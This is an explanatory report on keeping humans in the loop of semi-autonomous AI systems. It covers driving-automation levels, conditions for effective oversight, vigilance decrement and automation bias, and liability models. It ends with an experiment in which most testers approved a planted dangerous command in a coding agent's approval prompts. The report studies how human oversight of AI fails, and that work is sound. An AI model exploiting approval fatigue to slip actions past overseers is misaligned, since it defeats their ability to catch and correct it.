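# Keeping a human in the loop to reduce accidents with semi-autonomous AI systems

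## What a human in the loop is, and why one might prevent accidents

A driver on a motorway can switch on a feature that steers the car, holds its speed and brakes for traffic ahead. The driver may then not need to touch the wheel or pedals for miles. But the driver must still supervise the feature constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, according to SAE International (2021), the engineering body whose levels of driving automation carmakers and lawmakers use. The software makes most of the decisions, and the driver is there to correct the ones it gets wrong.

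People share control with other AI systems in much the same way. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, may ask a programmer for permission before it deletes a file. This request is called an approval prompt. A radiologist reviews a scan on which software has already marked a suspected bleed. The car, the coding agent and the scan-reading software are semi-autonomous systems, which means they decide and act partly by themselves while a person keeps some control over them. That person is the operator. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the operator's working conditions. A hospital is the deployer for its radiologists, while a private motorist has no deployer. The manufacturer is the company that designs and supplies the system, and in this report the term includes AI developers.

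It seems natural to expect the operator to make accidents less likely, and to do so more reliably if they have something to lose from carelessness. Legislators have acted on at least the first of these ideas. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Evidence is needed to tell how far the two ideas are true, but it helps to separate the parts of the argument for them first.

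### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system's action takes effect only after that person approves it or acts, as when a programmer answers an approval prompt. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in, as when a driver supervises an automated car on the motorway. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in the same way. People are out of the loop if nobody can fill either role.

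In everyday use, "keeping a human in the loop" covers both approving an AI system's actions and monitoring them, and people tend to fail at these jobs in different ways. Someone who must approve each action knows that a decision is due but may approve it without much scrutiny, while someone monitoring the system must first notice that a decision is needed.

The idea of a human in the loop comes from several fields. Aircraft had a simple autopilot, a gyroscope that kept the wings level, as early as 1909. Autopilots can now take off, navigate and land with little help, but pilots must still monitor them and override them if flight becomes unsafe. The phrase "out of the loop" appears in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and psychologists now also use it to describe how operators who only watch a machine lose skill and lose track of what it is doing. In 2012, Human Rights Watch divided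 weapons into those that a human must set off, those that a human can only call off, and those that involve no human action. Machine-learning engineers use "human in the loop" for people who help build a model, for instance by picking out the data most useful for refining it. This report does not use the term that way, because such work is not a safeguard at the moment a finished system is about to do harm.

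For cars there is a finer scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. Questions of shared control arise mostly at three of the levels:

- **Level 2, partial driving automation.** The feature steers and also brakes and accelerates. The driver supervises all the time.
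- **Level 3, conditional driving automation.** The feature drives under limited conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4, high driving automation.** The feature drives under limited conditions and never requires anyone to take over.

According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), Levels 3 and 4 differ largely in who serves as the fallback. A Level 3 system that malfunctions or leaves the conditions it can handle has to hand control back to the driver. SAE International's earlier summary, *Automated driving*, calls this a request to intervene, a notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A Level 3 driver is therefore neither quite on the loop nor quite out of it. The passengers of a Level 4 car are out of the loop, but someone else may not be. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered a remote supervisor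 who oversees a whole fleet without watching any car continuously. The cars refer critical situations to the supervisor but make split-second decisions without the supervisor.

A level applies to the feature in use, and one car can have features at several levels. It also describes the role the design expects a person to play, even if the person doesn't play it. In an example from SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The safety of a Level 2 car depends a good deal on how often its driver neglects that role.

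### The argument and where it stops

The case for keeping a person in place and giving that person reasons to take care has three premises.

1. The threat of liability does not deter a machine.
2. Some person still controls part of the outcome.
3. That person responds to incentives.

If all three hold, incentives to reduce accidents should target the person. Economists have built formal models of liability on this reasoning. Their usual account of accident law assumes a human injurer who takes precautions because carelessness could be expensive, whereas software has no wealth or freedom to lose.

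Legal pressure works only by influencing people. This does not make the machine dangerous, and the machine may well cause fewer accidents than a careless human would.

The premise about control is plausible because designers cannot foresee everything. A local driver may know that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street, when the car's software has no record of either. The driver also decides whether to switch the feature on. But the "some person" in the premise need not be the operator. The manufacturer controls the design, and could, for example, build cars that share what they learn about bad roads. So the three premises support incentives for manufacturers and deployers at least as well as they support incentives for the driver.

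People very likely respond to incentives when they have time to think about a choice. A driver who would have to pay for a crash has a reason not to use the feature in fog, or after a night without sleep. It is less obvious that the same threat keeps the driver watching an empty road in the second hour of a journey, and much of the research on automation bears on this question.

Another assumption, usually unstated, is that the person's interventions do more good than harm. People override good outputs as well as bad ones, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, warns that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. Suppose a system errs in one case out of 100 and its overseer catches half the errors. Over 10,000 cases, that prevents 50 errors. If the overseer also wrongly overrides one in 200 of the 9,900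 correct outputs, that adds about 50 new errors, which cancels the gain. The balance is better where a needless intervention does little harm, as when a robot arm stops for a minute, and worse where it is dangerous, as with hard braking in fast traffic. The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake.

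The argument applies to operators only while they have some control. A passenger asleep in a Level 4 car cannot prevent a crash, whatever the fine or bonus. Incentives can still work on the manufacturer and on the deployer who decides where the cars run, but that is a reason to hold companies to account rather than to keep a human in the loop.

### What an overseer needs

A person can have full control over an AI system, no control, or any degree in between, and can look like a safeguard without being one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

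- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or to its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only what the paper calls a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Exhaustion or drink can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
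- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests. A conflicting goal can spoil this as surely as ill will.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need little more than a working stop button and a clear view. Someone checking an AI system that ranks university applicants needs to be able to recognize unfair treatment in the rankings. The definition is deliberately vague, so a court or an employer cannot use it alone to decide whether a given overseer had enough of each.

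Langer and colleagues adopt the same four conditions in the Dagstuhl report. In the later framework, Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but organise their account around two activities, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires epistemic access, which means that the relevant signs must be available and the overseer must detect and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires causal power, which they take to include formal authority, skill and enough time. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. They also distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system reaches its limits, catching its errors, and relying on it selectively enough that the person and system together do better than either alone.

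The argument about incentives leaves a gap because incentives act mainly on two of the four conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues say that motivation and accountability support both of these, and also epistemic access, because a person who expects to answer for the result will try harder to find things out. They do not say that either adds causal power. Incentives cannot make up for a broken stop button or supply information that the sensors missed.

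Accountability can even backfire, according to the paper. If overseers must file a report each time they overrule the system, and doubt they could justify doing so, they may accept outputs they would otherwise have changed. The paper draws these hypotheses from psychology and does not test them.

Causal power and most of epistemic access have to come from the manufacturer, who designs the controls and displays, and from the deployer, who grants authority and time. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight that involved a drone crash, advises designers that where oversight exists to prevent harm, overseers need help understanding the situation and a real possibility of changing the outcome. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for the risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A deployer who punishes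 an overseer for missing something the screen never showed is therefore punishing someone who was not responsible, and the next overseer will miss it too.

An overseer's motivation to do the job well depends partly on how the deployer arranges it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many were willing to check every answer, but found that trying to do so was ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, and the researchers were looking for design ideas rather than measuring error rates.

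### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why willing people fail at this work. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

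Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. After months of only watching, that operator may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, unsure whether the problem is the plant or their own control of it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in at once doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. A Level 3 driver who gets a request to intervene is in a similar position, with seconds rather than minutes to understand the situation.

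Another irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The computer may weigh more factors, faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how the operator can judge even that. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

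People also become worse at detecting rare events the longer they spend monitoring, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Drawing on earlier laboratory work, Bainbridge wrote that "even a highly motivated human being" can maintain attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. If this is right, it seriously weakens the premise about incentives, because incentives are supposed to improve self-control and motivation can't raise this limit. Keeping people busy may not solve the problem either, since Bainbridge remarked that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

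Bainbridge still saw a role for operators. Her recommendations, which are all for manufacturers and deployers to carry out, include alarms for rare events, regular practice by hand or on a simulator, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. The most successful systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training. For failures that unfold within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the plant.

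Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it can affect someone who is alert and looking directly at the decision, so it threatens the person in the loop as well as the person on it. It is also partly reasonable because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, people have good grounds for turning their attention elsewhere when a system works well. If a coding agent asks a programmer for approval 10,000 times and is wrong once, spending 30 seconds properly checking each request would take more than 80 hours to catch that one error. When skipping checks has no bad consequences for a while, it becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness".

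Incentives should affect whether people skip checks more than they affect vigilance, because skipping a check is closer to a choice. A large enough penalty for the one bad approval could, in theory, make it worth spending the 80 hours on checks. But that penalty is seldom the overseer's only incentive. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a programmer whose employer counts finished tasks per week already has an incentive to skip checks.

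## Economic theory: how liability gives each party a reason to take care

A programmer who approves a bad command may lose an afternoon, while the customers whose records it deletes may lose far more. People have less reason to take care when someone else bears most of the harm. Economists see liability as a way to correct this, because a person who must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. They can use models to work out how much each party gains from being careful under a given rule, and which party would lose nothing if harm occurred. These models cannot predict whether an overseer will notice a rare error.

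### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a person pays for an accident only if they took less than due care, the level of precaution the law demands. American lawyers often define due care with the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, applies to human oversight of AI. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the loss (L). Suppose that checking an AI system's output takes $2 worth of someone's time and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 loss. The check prevents $10 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. Someone who understands the rule will make the check, since it costs $2 and frees them from liability.

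Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm however careful they were. They will still make the check, because it costs $2 and saves them $10 on average. But they also have a reason to take precautions that a court wouldn't ask about, such as using the system less. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Strict liability does give them a reason, because every extra mile adds to the damages they can expect to pay.

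Residual liability falls on the party that bears the loss when everyone has taken due care. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that only this party has a full incentive to take precautions that courts cannot verify, since everyone else can avoid liability by taking due care. This matters for AI because much of the risk depends on design. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, point out that AI systems tend to move control from users to producers, which may justify moving responsibility as well.

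### A model with an operator, a victim and a manufacturer

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, designed a liability rule for robots that share decisions with a person. Their model has an operator, a manufacturer and a third-party victim. The operator must have some control, though it can be as slight as heeding the robot's warnings and keeping it out of bad weather. The model excludes robots with no human in the loop and accidents unrelated to the robot's decisions, such as those caused by brake failure. It has no separate deployer, so a hospital and its radiologist would count as a single operator.

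The cost to society in this model is

(wz/r) p(x, y) L + wx + zy + r

where the symbols mean the following:

- x is the operator's care each time they use the robot, and w is how much they use it.
- y is the victim's care, and z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes them to the robot, such as walking near traffic.
- r is the manufacturer's spending on the robot, including research to make it safer.
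- p(x, y) is the probability of an accident before the effect of research, and it falls as either person takes more care.
- L is the loss if an accident happens.

The first term is the expected loss from accidents. It grows with w and z because an accident requires both parties to be active, and it shrinks as r rises. Care has a cost each time a party is active, so the formula multiplies x by w and y by z. Research is a separate term because the manufacturer pays for it once, and a safer algorithm stays safer however often people use it. Dividing by r also means that research makes human care less effective, because a safer robot leaves fewer accidents for a careful operator to prevent.

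Society does best when the value that people get from their activities exceeds this cost by as much as possible. For the operator's care, that requires

−(wz/r)(∂p/∂x) L = w.

The left side is the expected loss that a little more care would prevent, and the right side is what that care would cost over w uses. The operator should add care until the two are equal, and the same holds for the victim. For research, the condition is

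(wz/r²) p L = 1,

which means the manufacturer should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected losses by one dollar.

Guerra and colleagues propose manufacturer residual liability to meet both conditions. If only the operator or only the victim was careless, that party bears the loss. If both were careless, the loss falls on one or both, depending on the version of negligence law. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. This goes further than ordinary product liability, under which a court would probably not call a car defective just because its software had no record of one slippery stretch of road.

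They put residual liability on the manufacturer largely because courts can find out whether an operator ignored an alert but can hardly determine how much more research a company should have done. Residual liability gives the company a reason to do that research without being told. They also argue that a manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents can pass the cost on to operators through its prices. An operator who expects to pay cannot influence the manufacturer as easily, because buyers usually cannot tell how safe a robot is until they have used it for a while.

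### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. One operator uses a robot a fixed amount, and the victim can do nothing to avoid an accident. If x is spending on care and r is spending on research, both at least 1, the probability of an accident is 1/(xr). An accident causes a loss of 1,000, so the total cost is 1,000/(xr) + x + r. This is lowest at x = r = 10, where expected accident losses are also 10 and the total is 30.

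| Rule | Care, x | Research, r | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1 | 1 | 1,002 |
| Operator negligence only, due care 10 | 10 | 1 | 111 |
| Manufacturer strict liability, no operator duty | 1 | about 32 | about 64 |
| Manufacturer residual liability, due care 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

With no liability, both parties take minimum care. If only the operator can be liable, they spend 10 on care to avoid paying for accidents, and the manufacturer still spends 1 because it never pays. If the manufacturer pays for every accident, the operator takes minimum care and the manufacturer spends about 32 on research to compensate. Under residual liability, the operator takes due care and the manufacturer expects to pay for every accident that still happens, so it spends 10, the efficient amount.

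Most of the improvement comes from giving at least one party something to lose. A different formula could reverse the order of the two middle rows, but the reason residual liability reaches the minimum is more general. When deciding how much to spend, each party compares its own cost with the full loss that spending would prevent.

The same numbers show why Guerra and colleagues expect the rule to make safer robots cheaper. If the operator is careful, a manufacturer that spends r on research has a total cost of r + 100/r. This is 101 if it spends 1, 20 if it spends 10, and 25 if it spends 20. Price competition would therefore push companies towards spending 10, even if buyers knew nothing about safety.

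### Excessive use and the per-use fee

Residual liability gives operators a reason to be careful each time they use the robot, but no reason to use it less, because a careful operator pays only for their own care and not for the accidents that still happen. In the illustration, each trip costs the operator 10 in care and the manufacturer 10 in expected damages. An operator who values a trip at 15 will take it, although it costs society 20. In the model, use is efficient when the value of the last use equals (z/r)pL + x, but the operator ignores the first term.

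Guerra and colleagues would correct this with a fee for each use, equal to (z/r)pL, the expected accident cost that the use adds. In the illustration the fee is 10, and the operator no longer takes the trip worth 15. Manufacturers can often measure use, for example by counting a car's miles or a surgical robot's operations. They still have a reason to do research, because a company with a safer robot can charge a lower fee and win customers. But victims who aren't customers, such as pedestrians, pay no fee, so they may still expose themselves to too much risk. Guerra and colleagues accept this and call the rule second-best.

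The fee could also give operators a reason to rely less on automation where it is dangerous, if the manufacturer charged more for driving in fog than on a clear motorway. The model does not cover this because it includes only one kind of use.

### Who collects the evidence

To be compensated, a victim usually has to prove that the operator was negligent. Under residual liability, a careful victim is compensated whether or not the operator was negligent, and so has little reason to investigate. The manufacturer has a strong reason to investigate, because it owes nothing if it can show that the operator was negligent. Guerra and colleagues therefore expect manufacturers to install black boxes and dashboard cameras in cars, and decision logs in surgical robots. They consider this better than relying on victims for evidence, as in ordinary accidents, because a manufacturer can document what happened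 much more easily. Operators who know they are being recorded also have more reason to take care.

But a manufacturer benefits from evidence that the operator was careless, while evidence that the robot's warnings were confusing would help the other side. The manufacturer may also gain from issuing more warnings than anyone can attend to, because Guerra and colleagues count ignoring an alert as negligence. Approval prompts could serve the same purpose. If a user approves 200 requests a day from a coding agent, its developer has 200 records of approval, whether or not the user had time to read the requests. A law that relied on these records would need someone other than the manufacturer to decide what they should contain.

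### When due care is more than a person can manage

So far the operator in the illustration could choose any level of care, but real overseers can't if Bainbridge was right that even motivated people cannot watch a quiet display for long. Suppose a person can manage only x = 2, however much they have to lose.

If the law still requires 10 in care, the operator is negligent in every accident. The manufacturer never pays, so it spends the minimum on research. The total cost is 500 in expected accidents, 2 in care and 1 in research, or 503. This is nearly 17 times the original minimum total, which the same rule produced when the operator could meet the standard.

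If the law requires 2 from the operator, the operator meets the standard and the manufacturer pays for the remaining accidents. The manufacturer then spends about 22 on research, and the total cost is about 47. This is also lower than the 64 under strict manufacturer liability, because the operator still has a reason to take what little care they can.

The operator's penalty is no lower in the bad case. They face an expected bill of 500 and already do everything they can. The harm arises because the manufacturer has no reason to improve the robot. The operator becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Experiments on how many machine errors people catch should therefore help courts decide what to demand of operators.

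The illustration supports leaving the remedies to designers and employers, as Bainbridge did, but it also shows why designers might not act. As long as courts expect constant attention from operators, a manufacturer that makes it unnecessary pays for the research and saves nothing in damages.

### Adjusted negligence and damages paid to the state

Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, models accidents between human and algorithmic decision-makers and finds that several familiar negligence rules can efficiently govern both precautions and product safety. Talley adds that some American states would need substantial legal reform, and all would need to rethink what counts as fault for both human drivers and automated vehicles.

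Negligence rules for both parties also bring the total cost in the illustration to its minimum of 30, if courts require the operator to spend 10 on care and the manufacturer to spend 10 on research. If a court wrongly sets the research standard at 5, the manufacturer spends only 5 and the total cost is 35. Guerra and colleagues consider their own rule simpler because no court has to work out the right amount of research. But courts must still set the right standard of care for people, and the example with x = 2 shows how much a mistake in that standard can raise the total cost. Talley's call to rethink human fault applies to their rule too.

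Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a later stage, when most vehicles drive themselves and driver fault is largely irrelevant because travellers are not active drivers. Shavell argues that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about the same as having no liability, and proposes that the liable party pay damages to the state instead of to the victim.

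As a hypothetical example, suppose two automated cars collide and each side loses 100. With no liability, each side bears only its own loss of 100. If each must compensate the other, it pays 100 and receives 100, so it still has only 100 at stake. If each instead pays 100 to the state and receives nothing, it has 200 at stake, which is the full cost of the crash.

Guerra and colleagues object that if the state kept the money, victims would lose their compensation and have no reason to sue. Shavell's proposal is also of limited use for semi-autonomous systems, because it is meant for a time when the person in the car has little to do.

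*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) compares strict liability, negligence and hybrid rules for the users and producers of medical AI. Manufacturer residual liability is also a hybrid rule, which applies negligence to the people involved and strict liability to the manufacturer.

### Better AI can lower human effort

Guerra and colleagues assume that human care becomes less valuable as robots improve. Other researchers have studied how people react to this. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organisation that can give the final decision to either an AI system or a human employee. The employee must put in effort to find the best choice. The more reliable the AI, the less likely that effort is to matter, so the employee makes less of it. An organisation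 that needs the employee's effort may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, and may leave the decision with the employee to keep them motivated.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find the same effect when a user can be liable for harm. The AI's prediction is correct with probability q, and the user can put in effort to find out whether acting on it is worthwhile. The expected harm that an extra unit of effort prevents is proportional to 1 − q, so if accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, effort becomes a tenth as valuable. A perfectly rational user will then make less effort, which is efficient as long as they know how accurate the AI is. If they overestimate its accuracy, they make too little effort.

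Taking care can require effort as well as money. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI recommendation or work out the answer alone. The person can rationally accept the recommendation even when their own answer is more likely to be right, because the gain in accuracy may be too small to justify the effort. A liability rule can make the effort more worthwhile, and so can a design that makes the work easier.

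In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) ask how the best liability rule changes as AI improves. In their model, an operator gets a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check it before acting. The check detects an unreliable output only some of the time. The developer can invest in accuracy, but buyers cannot see how much it invests.

If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth its cost to society. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since it pays for no accidents and cannot charge extra for accuracy that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the operator may check too little because the developer pays for accidents. An operator with a reputation to protect may instead check too much or avoid useful risks, because the developer's liability does not cover damage to that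 reputation.

In one numerical example, the harm is 20 and a check costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of unreliable outputs. The paper's formulas imply that a liable operator checks favourable recommendations only when the AI is reliable between about 14 and 89 per cent of the time. Below that range, the operator doesn't act on the AI at all. Above it, the operator follows the AI without checking, which is efficient because the check costs more than the harm it prevents. The developer should bear the liability once reliability reaches a level somewhat below 89 per cent, because developer liability is then the better way to improve safety. Progress in AI can also cause harm along the way by leading operators to stop making checks that are still worthwhile.

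De Chiara and colleagues also study a rule close to manufacturer residual liability, in which the developer pays if the operator checked the output, and the operator pays otherwise. Operators then check more than they should, sometimes only to pass the liability on. But once the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile for the operator, nobody checks, so the developer never pays and stops investing. The same problem arises in the illustration with x = 2, but there it's because the operator can't meet the standard.

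This suggests that a duty to check every output is a poor long-term rule for an AI system that keeps improving. A better rule would reduce the duty as checks become less useful, and leave the developer liable for errors that nobody could be expected to catch.

### Can courts observe care?

Negligence rules work only if a court can tell whether someone was careful, which is easier for some kinds of care than others. A log can show that a driver's hands were off the wheel or that a doctor opened a scan for four seconds, but it cannot easily show whether the doctor thought about the scan. Obidzinski and Oytana treat the user's judgment effort as unobservable and conclude that courts cannot apply a negligence rule to it. If they are right, residual liability can make people take the visible steps of checking but cannot directly make them think about what they are checking.

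*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes choosing the liability rule according to what evidence is available. Fault-based liability works best where courts can reconstruct how the person and the AI system planned the action together, and strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is unavailable. This is sensible, though it could reward a company for keeping logs that are useful only as evidence against its customers.

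Occasional mistakes by courts may not matter very much. If, in the illustration, courts wrongly blame a careful operator after half of all accidents, the manufacturer expects to pay for only the other half, so it spends about 7 on research instead of 10. The total cost rises from 30 to about 31. A standard that nobody can meet is far worse, because courts then blame the operator after every accident, even though the operator could have done nothing more to prevent it.

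### Can the parties pay?

Liability also has little effect on people who could never pay. Suppose the operator in the illustration owns only 10 and the law requires care costing 10. An operator who spends only about 3 on care faces an expected payment of about 3 more, since they can lose no more than they own. Carelessness therefore costs them about 6, compared with 10 for due care. The manufacturer then owes nothing, because the operator was negligent, and the total cost is about 320.

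Liability gives operators a reason to be careful only if they have something to lose. Guerra and colleagues write that the efficiency of their rule does not depend on the operator's assets, but this is true only of accidents in which the operator was careful. One remedy is a rule from Hay and Spier (2005), under which the manufacturer pays whatever an insolvent user cannot. An employer who is liable for employees' carelessness can also often pay, and can change their workload.

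Insurance helps with the same problem but has limits. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models companies that promise to pay if an AI-assisted service fails, to prove that they keep people able to step in. Such a promise is credible only up to the company's capital and insurance cover. In the model, if insurers withdraw for long enough, courts may stop enforcing large promises and may not resume when cover returns. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, calibrated the model instead of estimating it from market data, and knows of no court that has accepted the legal argument the model depends on.

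### Do prices carry the risk?

A per-use fee works only if it reflects the risk. Guerra and colleagues assume a competitive market in which manufacturers can measure use and estimate the accident cost. A flat monthly subscription, which is common for software, would not discourage additional risky use.

Prices matter even more for rules that make the operator liable. Suppose the operator in the illustration bears every loss. If buyers can see how safe each robot is, they will pay more for a safer one, so the manufacturer will spend 10 on research. The total cost is then 30, the same as under residual liability. If buyers cannot see differences in safety, the manufacturer spends 1 on research, the operator spends about 32 on care, and the total cost is about 64. Similarly, in De Chiara and colleagues' model, operator liability is fully efficient if accuracy is public but leads to no investment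 if accuracy is private.

Buyers may also misjudge what they can see. Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability is best when users know the AI's accuracy, but may not be when users overestimate it. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but not always, because it gives the user less reason to make an effort and can even lead the manufacturer to choose lower accuracy. Their earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), models a manufacturer that chooses how many situations the AI handles without help. In that model, the operator's inattention is another possible reason to share liability.

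Still, liability for users sometimes influences design. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors' use of an AI that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients. As doctors' liability increases, they at first use the AI less for these patients. Once liability passes a certain point, the developer improves the AI's accuracy for them, and doctors use it more. The patients whom the rule was meant to protect may therefore lose access to the AI before it improves.

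### More than one company

The economic models mostly have a single manufacturer, but an AI agent may combine a model from one company, software from another and data from a third. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any party who could reduce the harm but faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. It says that at present the supervisor who approves the last step faces liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error does not.

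Deployers raise a similar problem. A hospital that gives its radiologists too little time per scan affects x without writing any of the software. *Liability or no liability* (Parisi, 2023) extends residual liability to other third parties who control part of the environment in which accidents happen, a description that fits many deployers. But only one party can bear all of the remaining loss. If a hospital and a manufacturer each pay half, each has only half the incentive to prevent it. A separate duty on the hospital to provide enough time and staff might work better, since a court can check a rota more easily than a research budget.

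### How much a loop lets a person do

The value of x that a person can manage also depends on what the system lets them change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe this with computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate. They treat the person as an oracle, an outside source the machine can consult during a calculation. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Stopping the machine does not count as a result.

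- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine makes no real queries. The person can stop it or let it finish. A route planner that offers one route to accept or reject works this way.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine makes one real query, at the end, and the answer is the final output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction.** The machine makes more than one real query, and there may be no fixed limit. The driver helps decide where to go, when to leave and where to stop.

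These categories do not match the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop. A programmer who can only approve or refuse a command is in the loop, but Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring. The mathematics also leaves out time and effort. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to choosing once from more than a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

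Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because it gives the person the most influence and reveals more of what the machine is doing. But a system that asks more questions isn't always better, since a long series of them can tire people out, and a stop button, though "trivial" in their sense, is sometimes enough. The theory describes what a person could change, but gives no estimate of how often they would change it for the better.

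More influence also makes blame harder to assign. If a person and a machine exchange dozens of decisions, even a complete log may not show which one caused the accident. This makes it harder to apply any rule that depends on finding the operator negligent, including manufacturer residual liability. Chiodo and colleagues suggest courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed a worker and nobody could prove whose asbestos caused the disease. The court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it caused.

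## Controlled experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

In the illustration above, the same liability rule led to a total cost of 30 or 503, depending on how much care a person could manage. Experiments can show how much care people do manage. Researchers give people a machine's outputs, including some that the researchers know are wrong, and count the errors that people correct. Some researchers also measure the quality of the final decisions, which matters because an overseer who catches errors may also change correct outputs to wrong ones.

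### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command.

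Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers approved, and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
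| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures don't track how any one person changed over time. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, this fall would be expected if testers learned to be careless, and users of the real product also approve nearly every prompt.

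The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers normally do, because none of their own code was at stake and a command that would wipe a company's database can do little damage in a test environment. A tester who realised this could approve the command without being reckless. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive, and the planted command was easier to recognise than many real mistakes would be. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide at best to what programmers would catch in their own projects.

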